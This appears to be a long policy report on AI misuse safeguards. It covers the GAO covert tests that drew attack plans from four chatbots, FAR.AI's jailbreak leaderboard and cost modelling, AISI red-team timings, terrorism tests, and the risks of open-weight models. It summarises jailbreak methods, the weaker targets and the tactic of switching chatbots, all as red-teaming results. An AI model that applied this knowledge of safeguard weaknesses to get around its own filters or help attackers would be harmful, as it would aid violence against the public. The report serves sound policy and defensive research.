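Anthropic's record shows that a company's promise to pause may be weak evidence that it will. In its first framework, in 2023, the company committed to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it removed that commitment, arguing that stopping while competitors carried on would not make anyone safer. The new version kept a much narrower promise to delay, which applied only if Anthropic led the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

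The argument has some merit, because customers would move to other developers whose filters might be worse. But it also applies to almost any costly safeguard, and commitments are useful for exactly those safeguards. SB 53 was already in effect but did not prevent the change, because it lets companies rewrite their frameworks.

Nine months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had nonetheless stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In a passage that Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei describes the classifiers as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Some launches will be late as a result. Amodei also announced a separate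 delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. No specific incident prompted that delay, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The release pause is the most direct link so far between the quality of a company's misuse filters and its freedom to sell a new model. It also suggests that the January figures are out of date. A filter that worked well for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not be good enough for a model that can beat experts at some biology tasks, because each harmful request it misses could do more harm.

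But Anthropic sets the standard, runs most of the tests and decides when the filters are good enough. Such decisions may become harder. The company raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, and some of its new shareholders may object to giving up revenue while competitors keep selling. As a public benefit corporation, however, it has more legal room than an ordinary company to put safety ahead of profit.

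Amodei wants a law that would bind competitors too. The essay proposes, among other things, blocking the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match. If Congress enacted such a law, a developer in Anthropic's position would have to keep its model off the market until its filters passed, and a regulator could decide what counts as passing. For now, Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes. Doing so would break California law only if Anthropic had promised something stricter in its own framework. In the EU, where it has signed the Code of Practice, it would have to explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk was acceptable.

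## How the safeguards hold up against determined users

Outside testers still get past the safeguards of leading AI systems, though some systems now take far more effort than others. In spring 2026, US government investigators got a feasible attack plan from each of four popular chatbots in under 12 hours. A much larger automated test that summer found dozens of universal jailbreaks for two leading models and none for two others. Developers have generally protected their models best against requests about biological weapons, and less well against planning for ordinary bombings and shootings.

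### Four attack plans from four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO's researchers randomly assigned each platform in April to one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb or an attack on the electrical grid. They tested each platform once.

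GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that all four AI systems produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. Two gave plans for a vehicle bomb designed to cause mass casualties. The other two gave plans for attacking the power grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. The plans included specific targets, locations and times, and each took less than 12 hours to produce.

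The safeguards reacted in all four runs, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with what GAO calls common techniques. Boko Haram's trained users described much the same pattern, in which safeguards reacted but didn't stop a user who kept going. Under a law that only required developers to detect misuse, all four runs might count as successes.

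GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a large city's bomb squad, to check whether the plans were feasible. These checks would probably identify a plan that was bound to fail. But an attacker would still have to get the materials, build the device and avoid arrest, and the test could not measure how many people would manage that.

GAO says the platforms combined existing information into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". That would be considerable uplift, but GAO describes no comparison group that planned the same attacks with a search engine, so the time saved is an estimate. A comparison group can change the conclusion a lot, as it did in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, where the group without AI did about as well as the group with it.

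Four runs are also a small sample. If investigators this skilled succeeded only half the time, they would still get four plans out of four in about one of every 16 four-run tests. Because GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan, the results can't show whether one company's safeguards are better than another's.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they continually test and update their safeguards and use several layers of protection. All four said they had made improvements since the spring. They may well have, but checking would take a second covert test on the current models. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told reporters that the technology in its current state "can be dangerous".

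None of the four plans would count as a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, so a developer could comply with that law without testing for any of them.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the components for the other 500. FAR.AI then ran the attacks against the flagship models of the four companies in GAO's test.

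The team wrote 72 harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got usable answers to at least 75% of the requests in one field, or 54 of the 72. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it worked on fewer than four. The team then screened the remaining attacks with 24 new requests and used the full set only for those that passed.

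| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average spending per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model, so someone who did might succeed more often.

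The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models, including the two that failed in every other field. The expert had found ten on the older Grok 4.3 but found none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, so SpaceXAI evidently fixed the problem only in biology.

FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), wrongly claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field. The technical report shows that the attack failed in biology.

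Software graded the answers, and the team checked its grades against human judgements of 600 responses. The software wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed about 24% of the real successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The counts of zero look more reliable, because human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 responses from slightly older Claude and GPT models.

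Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or gave any uplift. Jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 less accurate, but the team cites newer research which found that this effect disappears as models become more capable. If so, developers can't rely on the loss of accuracy as a last line of defence.

FAR.AI's clean result for Fable 5 came from a version whose safeguards Anthropic had recently strengthened. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic restored public access to the model on 1 July, after adding the classifier that satisfied the Commerce Department. FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July. The new classifier probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, had no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test either.

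### How FAR.AI estimated the cost of a jailbreak

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on testing each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a criminal needs only one jailbreak, and 63 slight variations on one idea are less of a problem than 63 separate weaknesses.

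Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled a single attacker on a budget, who tries one attack after another in random order. The attacker tests each on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. An attack that passes gets a longer test, for a total of 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first one that proves reliable. Roughly:

cost = price per request × attacks tried × requests per attack

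For example, if a request costs 5 cents, an attack takes 20 requests on average, and the attacker has to try 100 attacks before one works, the cost is $100. The full model also raises the estimate when the successful attacks are nearly identical.

This method gives higher figures than the averages. Leaving out biology, one universal jailbreak would cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. The order of the fields can also change. Cyber was Grok's cheapest field by average spending, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by this method, perhaps because many of the cyber jailbreaks resembled each other.

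FAR.AI estimates that finding a jailbreak for either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost "more than $14,200". None of its attacks on these models succeeded, so it uses a statistical limit to estimate the cost. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about three in 1,000. FAR.AI then calculates the cost of finding an attack that rare. The estimate applies only to people who search the way FAR.AI did. A better method could find a jailbreak for less, or these attacks might not include one at all.

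FAR.AI compares Grok's average with this modelled limit when it says costs varied "over a hundredfold". If both figures are modelled, the gap is at least 24-fold for Gemini in cyber and at least 139-fold for Grok in chemistry, and the ranking stays the same.

Legislators should be careful about putting a dollar figure like this into law. The estimate is proportional to what the developer charges per request, so a company could double its apparent security by doubling its prices. The number of attacks an evaluator has to try would be a better measure.

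### Results for newer models

All four companies have released newer models since July. The best public figures on some of them come from Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests and tests models with attacks drawn from them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds:

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
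|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would be more likely than not to get one harmful answer about chemical weapons within 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and within 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. One answer is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates don't show that OpenAI's safeguards have become worse since FAR.AI's test. Google's model still seems easier to break than OpenAI's. Unlike in FAR.AI's test, all three models' safeguards did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, perhaps only because the two organisations asked different questions.

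Gray Swan ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November in which 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Overall, 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. About a quarter of the participants (1,179 people) got past a safeguard at least once, and they averaged more than 130 successes each. Safeguards may therefore do little against the minority who are skilled at getting past them, even if they stop most people.

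There is only weak evidence that Grok has improved. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from a company that sells security products, ranked Grok 4.7 third among leading models, behind two of Anthropic's. F5 uses its own scoring, so a high rank doesn't mean Grok would now pass FAR.AI's test.

### Two tests on terrorism

FAR.AI and Gray Swan mostly test for weapons and hacking. Tech Against Terrorism built a test from 152 ways terrorists might misuse a model. Its pilot covered 26 of them and graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. The pilot was easy to pass because the testers used no jailbreaks, asked each question only once and never followed up.

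Even so, about a third of the responses gave more help than a search engine would with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. The testers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and compared the results with the models' answers, a baseline that GAO's test appears to lack. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went further than public sources, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

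The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. A test that looked only for the wording of a refusal could mistake these for safe answers. The share of requests that models complied with also ranged from 17% to 42% depending on how testers phrased the same technical content. A company that writes its own test questions, as companies do in China, could therefore improve its score by rewording them, without improving its model.

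The average overstates how often ordinary chatbots help. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, and somebody had deliberately removed the safeguards from two of those, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Leaving out these two would lower the share of helpful responses from about 33% to 28%, assuming every model gave the same number of responses and all of the two models' compliance counted as real help. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest.

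Kitson (2026) reports in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* that Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 systems and 60% failed. The results, published in October, came from hundreds of prompts that imitated people organising terrorist activities. Every altered model failed, so the overall failure rate depends heavily on how many were in the sample. If 40 of 130 systems were altered, for example, 78 systems would have failed in total, but only 38 of the 90 unaltered ones, or 42%. Kitson gives neither the number of altered models nor the pass mark, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to how the chatbots most people use would perform.

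### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the experts tried to get help with biological weapons from two leading systems released six months apart. They broke the older system in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

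This is real progress, but AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

The 40-fold figure compares only two systems, in a field that developers defend unusually well. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gave some less favorable comparisons in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. The latest models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", and it does depend on who is attacking and what they already know.

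Safeguards against hacking requests may have become stronger since then. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for topics outside biology, although the two figures may come from different models.

Six or seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for an angry teenager but a much smaller one for a group like Boko Haram, which has dedicated AI units. Attackers also need to find a universal jailbreak only once. They can then use it for many requests and share it with others until the developer notices and fixes it.

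AISI found almost no link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. Robustness depended on how much work the developer had put into its defences. Lawmakers can therefore reasonably expect a company with a weak filter to do better, because its competitors have shown that money and effort help.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

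In GAO's test, Claude and ChatGPT both helped plan an attack. About three months later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. The companies had updated their products in between, but the two tests would probably have produced different results even if they had been run on the same day.

One reason is that FAR.AI and GAO counted different things as a failure. FAR.AI needed an attack that worked on at least 54 of 72 requests. An attack that worked on 30 would not have counted, even though it might give a bomber everything he wanted. GAO's investigators needed only one plan per platform. The jailbreak that led the Commerce Department to restrict Fable 5 in June was also narrow, so a test for universal jailbreaks could easily have missed it.

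FAR.AI also fixed its attacks in advance. Some included a follow-up message, but none changed in response to the model's replies. A person can read a refusal and try something else, and has up to 12 hours to do so. Timm and colleagues left out automated attacks that adapt because they are too expensive to run thousands of times, but acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. AISI's experts do adapt, which helps explain why they broke every system they tried while FAR.AI found nothing on two of the four it tested.

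Requests about biological weapons are easier to block than requests about shootings, because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen deadlier. Planning a shooting involves maps, opening hours, event calendars and questions about legal firearms, all of which millions of people ask about for ordinary reasons. A filter strict enough to stop every such plan would also block ordinary questions from tourists and hunters. AISI likewise suggests that categories with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend.

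Tech Against Terrorism's pilot shows the same pattern. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (avoiding detection), planning with AI agents, and autonomous operations. Terrorist groups need help with such activities much more often than with nerve agents.

Developers' priorities probably explain part of this gap. According to Timm and colleagues, companies have put the most effort into safeguards against biological weapons and hacking. Companies' own safety frameworks and the laws in California and the EU also concentrate on these dangers. A company with a limited budget has good reason to spend it on the risks that regulators will check. Legislators who want better protection against vehicle bombs will probably have to name them in the law.

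Account monitoring may be more useful than a filter here, because an account that has triggered the safeguards several times and then asks about crowds deserves a closer look. In GAO's test, the platforms had this kind of evidence but would have had to act on it within 12 hours.

### Trying the next chatbot

A user who fails with one chatbot can try another, and Boko Haram's AI units already had accounts on several. Suspending an account doesn't prevent this, because the other companies generally don't know about the suspension.

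Attackers can try more than one chatbot, so the weakest one matters more than the average. Suppose a would-be attacker tries four equally capable chatbots. Three of them stop the attacker 90% of the time, the fourth does so only 50% of the time, and their failures are unrelated. The chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5), or about 64%. If the three stronger chatbots improve to 99%, the chance falls only to 51%. If the weakest improves to 90% instead, the chance falls to 34%.

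A user who knows which chatbot has the weakest safeguards would start with that one. One candidate in 2026 was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every field, including terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous version still worked unchanged.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker who switches between models may give up, or attract the attention of the authorities, before finding one that helps. Companies could make this more likely by warning each other about dangerous users. American banks already have legal protection when they share information about suspected money launderers and terrorist financiers. A similar rule for AI companies would need strict limits, since a novelist wrongly flagged by one company's filter could lose access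 to every company's models.

### What a common legal minimum could do

If the weakest service matters most, the case for a minimum standard that applies to every developer is strong. FAR.AI has proposed one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or easily discovered jailbreak from FAR.AI's set may reliably produce usable help with CBRN weapons, explosives or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet it with published methods that several companies already use.

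This standard would require much more of Company A, whose framework ignores jailbreaks, than SB 53 does. It would also be realistic, since two of the four flagship models had no universal jailbreaks in July. AISI's record suggests that every model would have failed a stricter rule that no expert may ever find a universal jailbreak.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services. This would be a fairly easy way to start, because a buyer can set conditions without a new law covering all developers, but it would have little effect on companies that don't sell to governments. A legislature could instead tell a regulator to adopt a particular edition of the standard, as many American states do with privately written building codes. The regulator would have to approve each update, which is slower but stops a private organisation from changing the law by itself.

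The standard needs some additions before it could work as law. Developers could train their models to resist the listed attacks and little else, so the regulator would also need to test them with secret attacks. The standard also lacks a limit on wrongful refusals, such as the one China has. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) shows another way to discourage them, with an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, and gives more weight to the refusals.

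FAR.AI's standard includes explosives, which makes it broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk. It would cover the vehicle bombs in GAO's test, but not the plans to attack the grid with firearms or a drone. Such plans would be hard to add to the standard for the same reason they are hard to filter, and a regulator might do better to require monitoring of suspicious accounts than to demand a high refusal rate.

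A national minimum would also not cover some foreign services or any open-weight model that people run on their own computers. The minimum could still be worthwhile if those models are less capable. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and easy to get, giving governments and companies time to prepare. The length of the delay depends on how quickly the models outside the law catch up.

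## Models that can be downloaded and altered

Most chatbot safeguards depend on the developer running the model. An open-weight model runs on other people's computers, so its developer cannot comply with a law that requires it to monitor users, fix a jailbreak or withdraw the model. Removing dangerous material from the training data is the safeguard most likely to last after release, but it works better against biological weapons than against hacking. The law can still impose duties on developers before release, and on companies that host models or rent out the computers to run them.

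### Monitoring, patching and withdrawal

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic switched the model off for everyone and added a classifier before bringing it back. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither. Downloaded copies keep working after the developer deletes the file from its own website, and criminals can keep using the old version after it publishes a corrected one. The developer also never sees what people ask the model on their own machines.

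AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. The published weights include refusal training, but people who have them can often remove it easily. For example, altered open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to Bengio and colleagues.

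A duty to monitor that covers open-weight models therefore effectively bans publishing them, because a developer is in breach as soon as it publishes one. But if the law exempts these models, any developer can escape the duty by publishing its weights.

EU law only partly deals with downloadable models. The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation requirements, but Article 55 still applies to models with systemic risk. The Commission can order the recall of such a model, which would remove it from official websites and from companies that comply, but not from the hard drive of a terrorist who had already downloaded it.

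### What the July tests of Kimi K3 found

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In between, British and American government testers (UK AISI and CAISI) examined the version on Moonshot's own service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking but ahead of every earlier open-weight model.

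One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

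The other test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but a criminal using the public version of a closed model would first have to get past its filters. The scores therefore overstate how much more an ordinary criminal could get from the American models than from K3.

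The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers conclude that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone gave it initial access. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who ran it ten times would have about a 65% chance of at least one success, although failed attempts against a real company might alert someone.

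The two governments published these results on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later. Neither government had a law that could have required Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, to delay the release.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October, Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. During that extra training, the model steadily improved at breaking into software. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general text it used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

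Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the result with a version it had trained without the cuts, on an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for four models:

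| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The extra training would have raised the score by about 57 points, and removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or a sixth. The released model fails twice as often as the version trained with that data, but it still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3 did in July.

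These percentages don't show how much real software K3.1 Pro can break into. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but didn't get its own code to run in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, so Moonshot's test is probably easier. The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is more useful because both were scored on the same test.

It is also a weak test of data removal. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so removing data could not affect what K3 had already learned. K3 also remains available, and anyone with enough computing power could train it further on the material Moonshot removed.

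AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim falls short of making the model harmless. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's model had already scored higher on the same test, so cutting K3.1 Pro's hacking ability further would have done little to hinder attackers.

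This principle has the same weakness as the closed developers' habit of measuring risk against their competitors. It controls how soon criminals get an ability, but under it no ability is ever too dangerous to publish. Moonshot's limit rises as the closed models improve. The company published the weights on 4 November.

### Why data removal suits biology better than hacking

*Deep Ignorance*, from August 2025, is a stricter test because it removed material relevant to biological weapons from the data before training models from scratch. A list of terms flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then selected which of those to drop. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

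*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models for "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology closely related to weapons but safer to ask about. It reports that models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions, while their general knowledge hardly changed. Another method, which trains a finished model to break off when it starts on a dangerous subject, did about as well in these tests.

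The methods differ much more in how well they withstand retraining. Developers can try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject, but Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on fewer than 100 examples reversed this. The filtered models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats (about as much as 2,000 novels), more than ten times as much as earlier methods withstood. Retraining has to teach these models the subject for the first time, whereas a model trained to suppress it may still have the knowledge.

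There are two reasons for caution. First, the filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and K3 has about 400 times as many. A model that large might work out some of the missing facts from the remaining training data. Second, the filtered models could use dangerous information that the researchers put in the prompt, so someone who has the right papers, or a search tool that finds them, can recover part of what the filter removed. A novice who doesn't know what to look for gains less from this.

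Results also depend on the filter. When Anthropic removed text about CBRN weapons from a training set in 2025, the model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter cut the model's margin above chance by about a third. Its scores in general subjects such as coding and mathematics stayed about the same.

General tests like these could easily miss a loss that matters to a few people. A filter that removes papers on how viruses spread between animals may leave a model's average score unchanged but make the model much less useful to a vaccine laboratory. The developer could offer such laboratories an unfiltered version on its own servers, with identity checks, and publish only the filtered one.

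Hacking is harder to filter out because it depends less on rare facts. A model can't easily deduce which change makes a virus more dangerous, since that knowledge comes from experiments described in a fairly small number of papers. A software flaw, however, is visible in the code itself. A model that can find a bug to fix it can usually find the same bug to exploit it, and it can test an idea in seconds where a biologist would wait weeks. Removing enough programming data to prevent this would ruin the model for paying customers. In Moonshot's result, as one would expect, five-sixths of the improvement in hacking survived the cuts.

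A law could reasonably require developers to filter biological weapons material out of the training data for large open-weight models. Filtering out hacking material would achieve much less. Filtering would achieve almost nothing against ordinary attack planning, because a chatbot can help someone choose a crowded street using maps and common sense.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI measured the gap in hacking ability by pairing each open-weight model with a closed one that performed about equally well and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on 70 short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer simulated attacks. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its earlier estimate for general ability, based on outside data, was four to eight months.

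In ordinary programming, the gap between downloadable and proprietary models has nearly closed. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. According to AISI, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it 70 times for the price of one run with Claude.

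A duty that binds only closed services therefore protects the public from a new ability for only a matter of months. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. At the measured lag, open-weight models would have caught up between August and November. AISI warns that the past lag may not predict how soon they catch up, and K3 was still far behind in July. But legislators should take the pace into account, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even with a seven-month lag, open-weight models would match the closed models on sale at its passage almost a year before those measures began.

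How much those months help depends on the crime. Software companies can use the best closed models during that time to find and repair flaws in their software, so that later attackers can't exploit them. Half a year helps much less against a biological weapon, because countries can't develop and stockpile vaccines that quickly. The lag doesn't help at all against a vehicle bomb, because models that people downloaded long ago can already help with one.

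### What open models are good for

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. AISI adds that users can adapt such a model to a particular task and pay only for the computing. Researchers need access to the weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own.

Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it has been downloaded, which frustrates regulators but also protects customers' independence. The customers who lost Fable 5 overnight in June had done nothing wrong. If they had been running an open-weight model, a letter from the commerce secretary to its developer could not have stopped them from using it.

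In summer 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open weights. They argued that open models widen access, strengthen competition, give users control and contribute to security (Slater, *Supporting Openness & Safety*, 2026). They asked for targeted measures against real risks instead of sweeping restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, according to Masnick (2026), and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic also opposes a blanket ban (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026), but Masnick argues that Anthropic would ban everything that makes open models good.

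On security, Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders outnumber attackers, own more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. He also thinks that serious attackers will avoid closed models because their use is monitored. Anthropic's reports contradict this, since the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used Claude, a closed model, for large thefts. But Britain's NCSC found in November that attackers were pairing their tools with cheap open models, as Saxe would expect.

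In October, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the month as the point when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise, but he also sees the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system is working. Many disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws first, so they are not conclusive evidence that the risk has grown.

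Delaying the release of open models would preserve nearly all these benefits. A hospital that wants privacy can usually manage with a six-month-old model, and so can most researchers. The case for open models is therefore strong against a ban, but much weaker against a rule that the most capable ones be tested before release.

### Duties before release and duties on hosts

Counterterrorism specialists have proposed that developers try to strip the safeguards from their own models before publishing them, and report the results. OpenAI went further before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how staff retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk.

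A legal duty could follow this example. Because refusal training is so easy to remove, a regulator could ignore how often the model refuses and consider only what an altered copy can do. Company A's 80% refusal rate would then not count. The test can still underestimate what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to retrain models and connect them to tools. A mistake is also permanent, so the law should require a wider safety margin than it does for a closed model.

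Staged release would give testers time to examine a model before its weights are public. The developer first offers the model on its own servers, then gives the weights to vetted researchers, and publishes them last. Moonshot already does a short version of this. It published K3's weights 11 days after the model went into service, and K3.1 Pro's after 12 days. The British and American testers took only a week to publish their first results on K3. A law could extend the gap to, say, 90 days and let a regulator block publication of the weights. The main danger is that the weights leak, which becomes more likely as more researchers hold them.

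Hosting and computing companies could take on some of the duties that the developer cannot perform. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of roughly five to ten high-end AI chips. Few criminals own such equipment, so most would have to rent it or use a company that runs the model for paying customers. Both kinds of company can check customers' identities, as banks do, and those that run the model can also add classifiers. Every altered model in Tech Against Terrorism's October test failed, and websites that distribute models could refuse copies advertised as having no safeguards.

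These checks would miss small models that run on a laptop, files shared privately, and any host in a country with laxer rules. They would also reduce privacy. A hospital that rents computers to run its own model would lose much of the benefit if the rental company had to read its prompts. Identity checks for large customers are less intrusive and would still give the police a starting point for an investigation.

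Slater complains that too many proposals assume a single company that makes a product, controls its distribution and governs its use. Open-source developers in California pointed out such mismatches to legislators and got bills changed. Splitting the duties would fix most of this problem. The developer would be responsible for testing before release, and whoever runs the model for customers would be responsible for monitoring those customers.

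### Whether the SAFE AI Act would end open release

Opponents of the SAFE AI Act draft object that it would end the open release of frontier models in the United States. It could do so even without a ban if the government's safety standards under the draft required developers to be able to monitor their models or shut them down, because no open-weight model could meet that requirement.

Under the draft's liability clause, a company that published its model's weights could also face claims over copies that strangers have altered and that it can't see, so its lawyers would probably tell it to stop publishing them.

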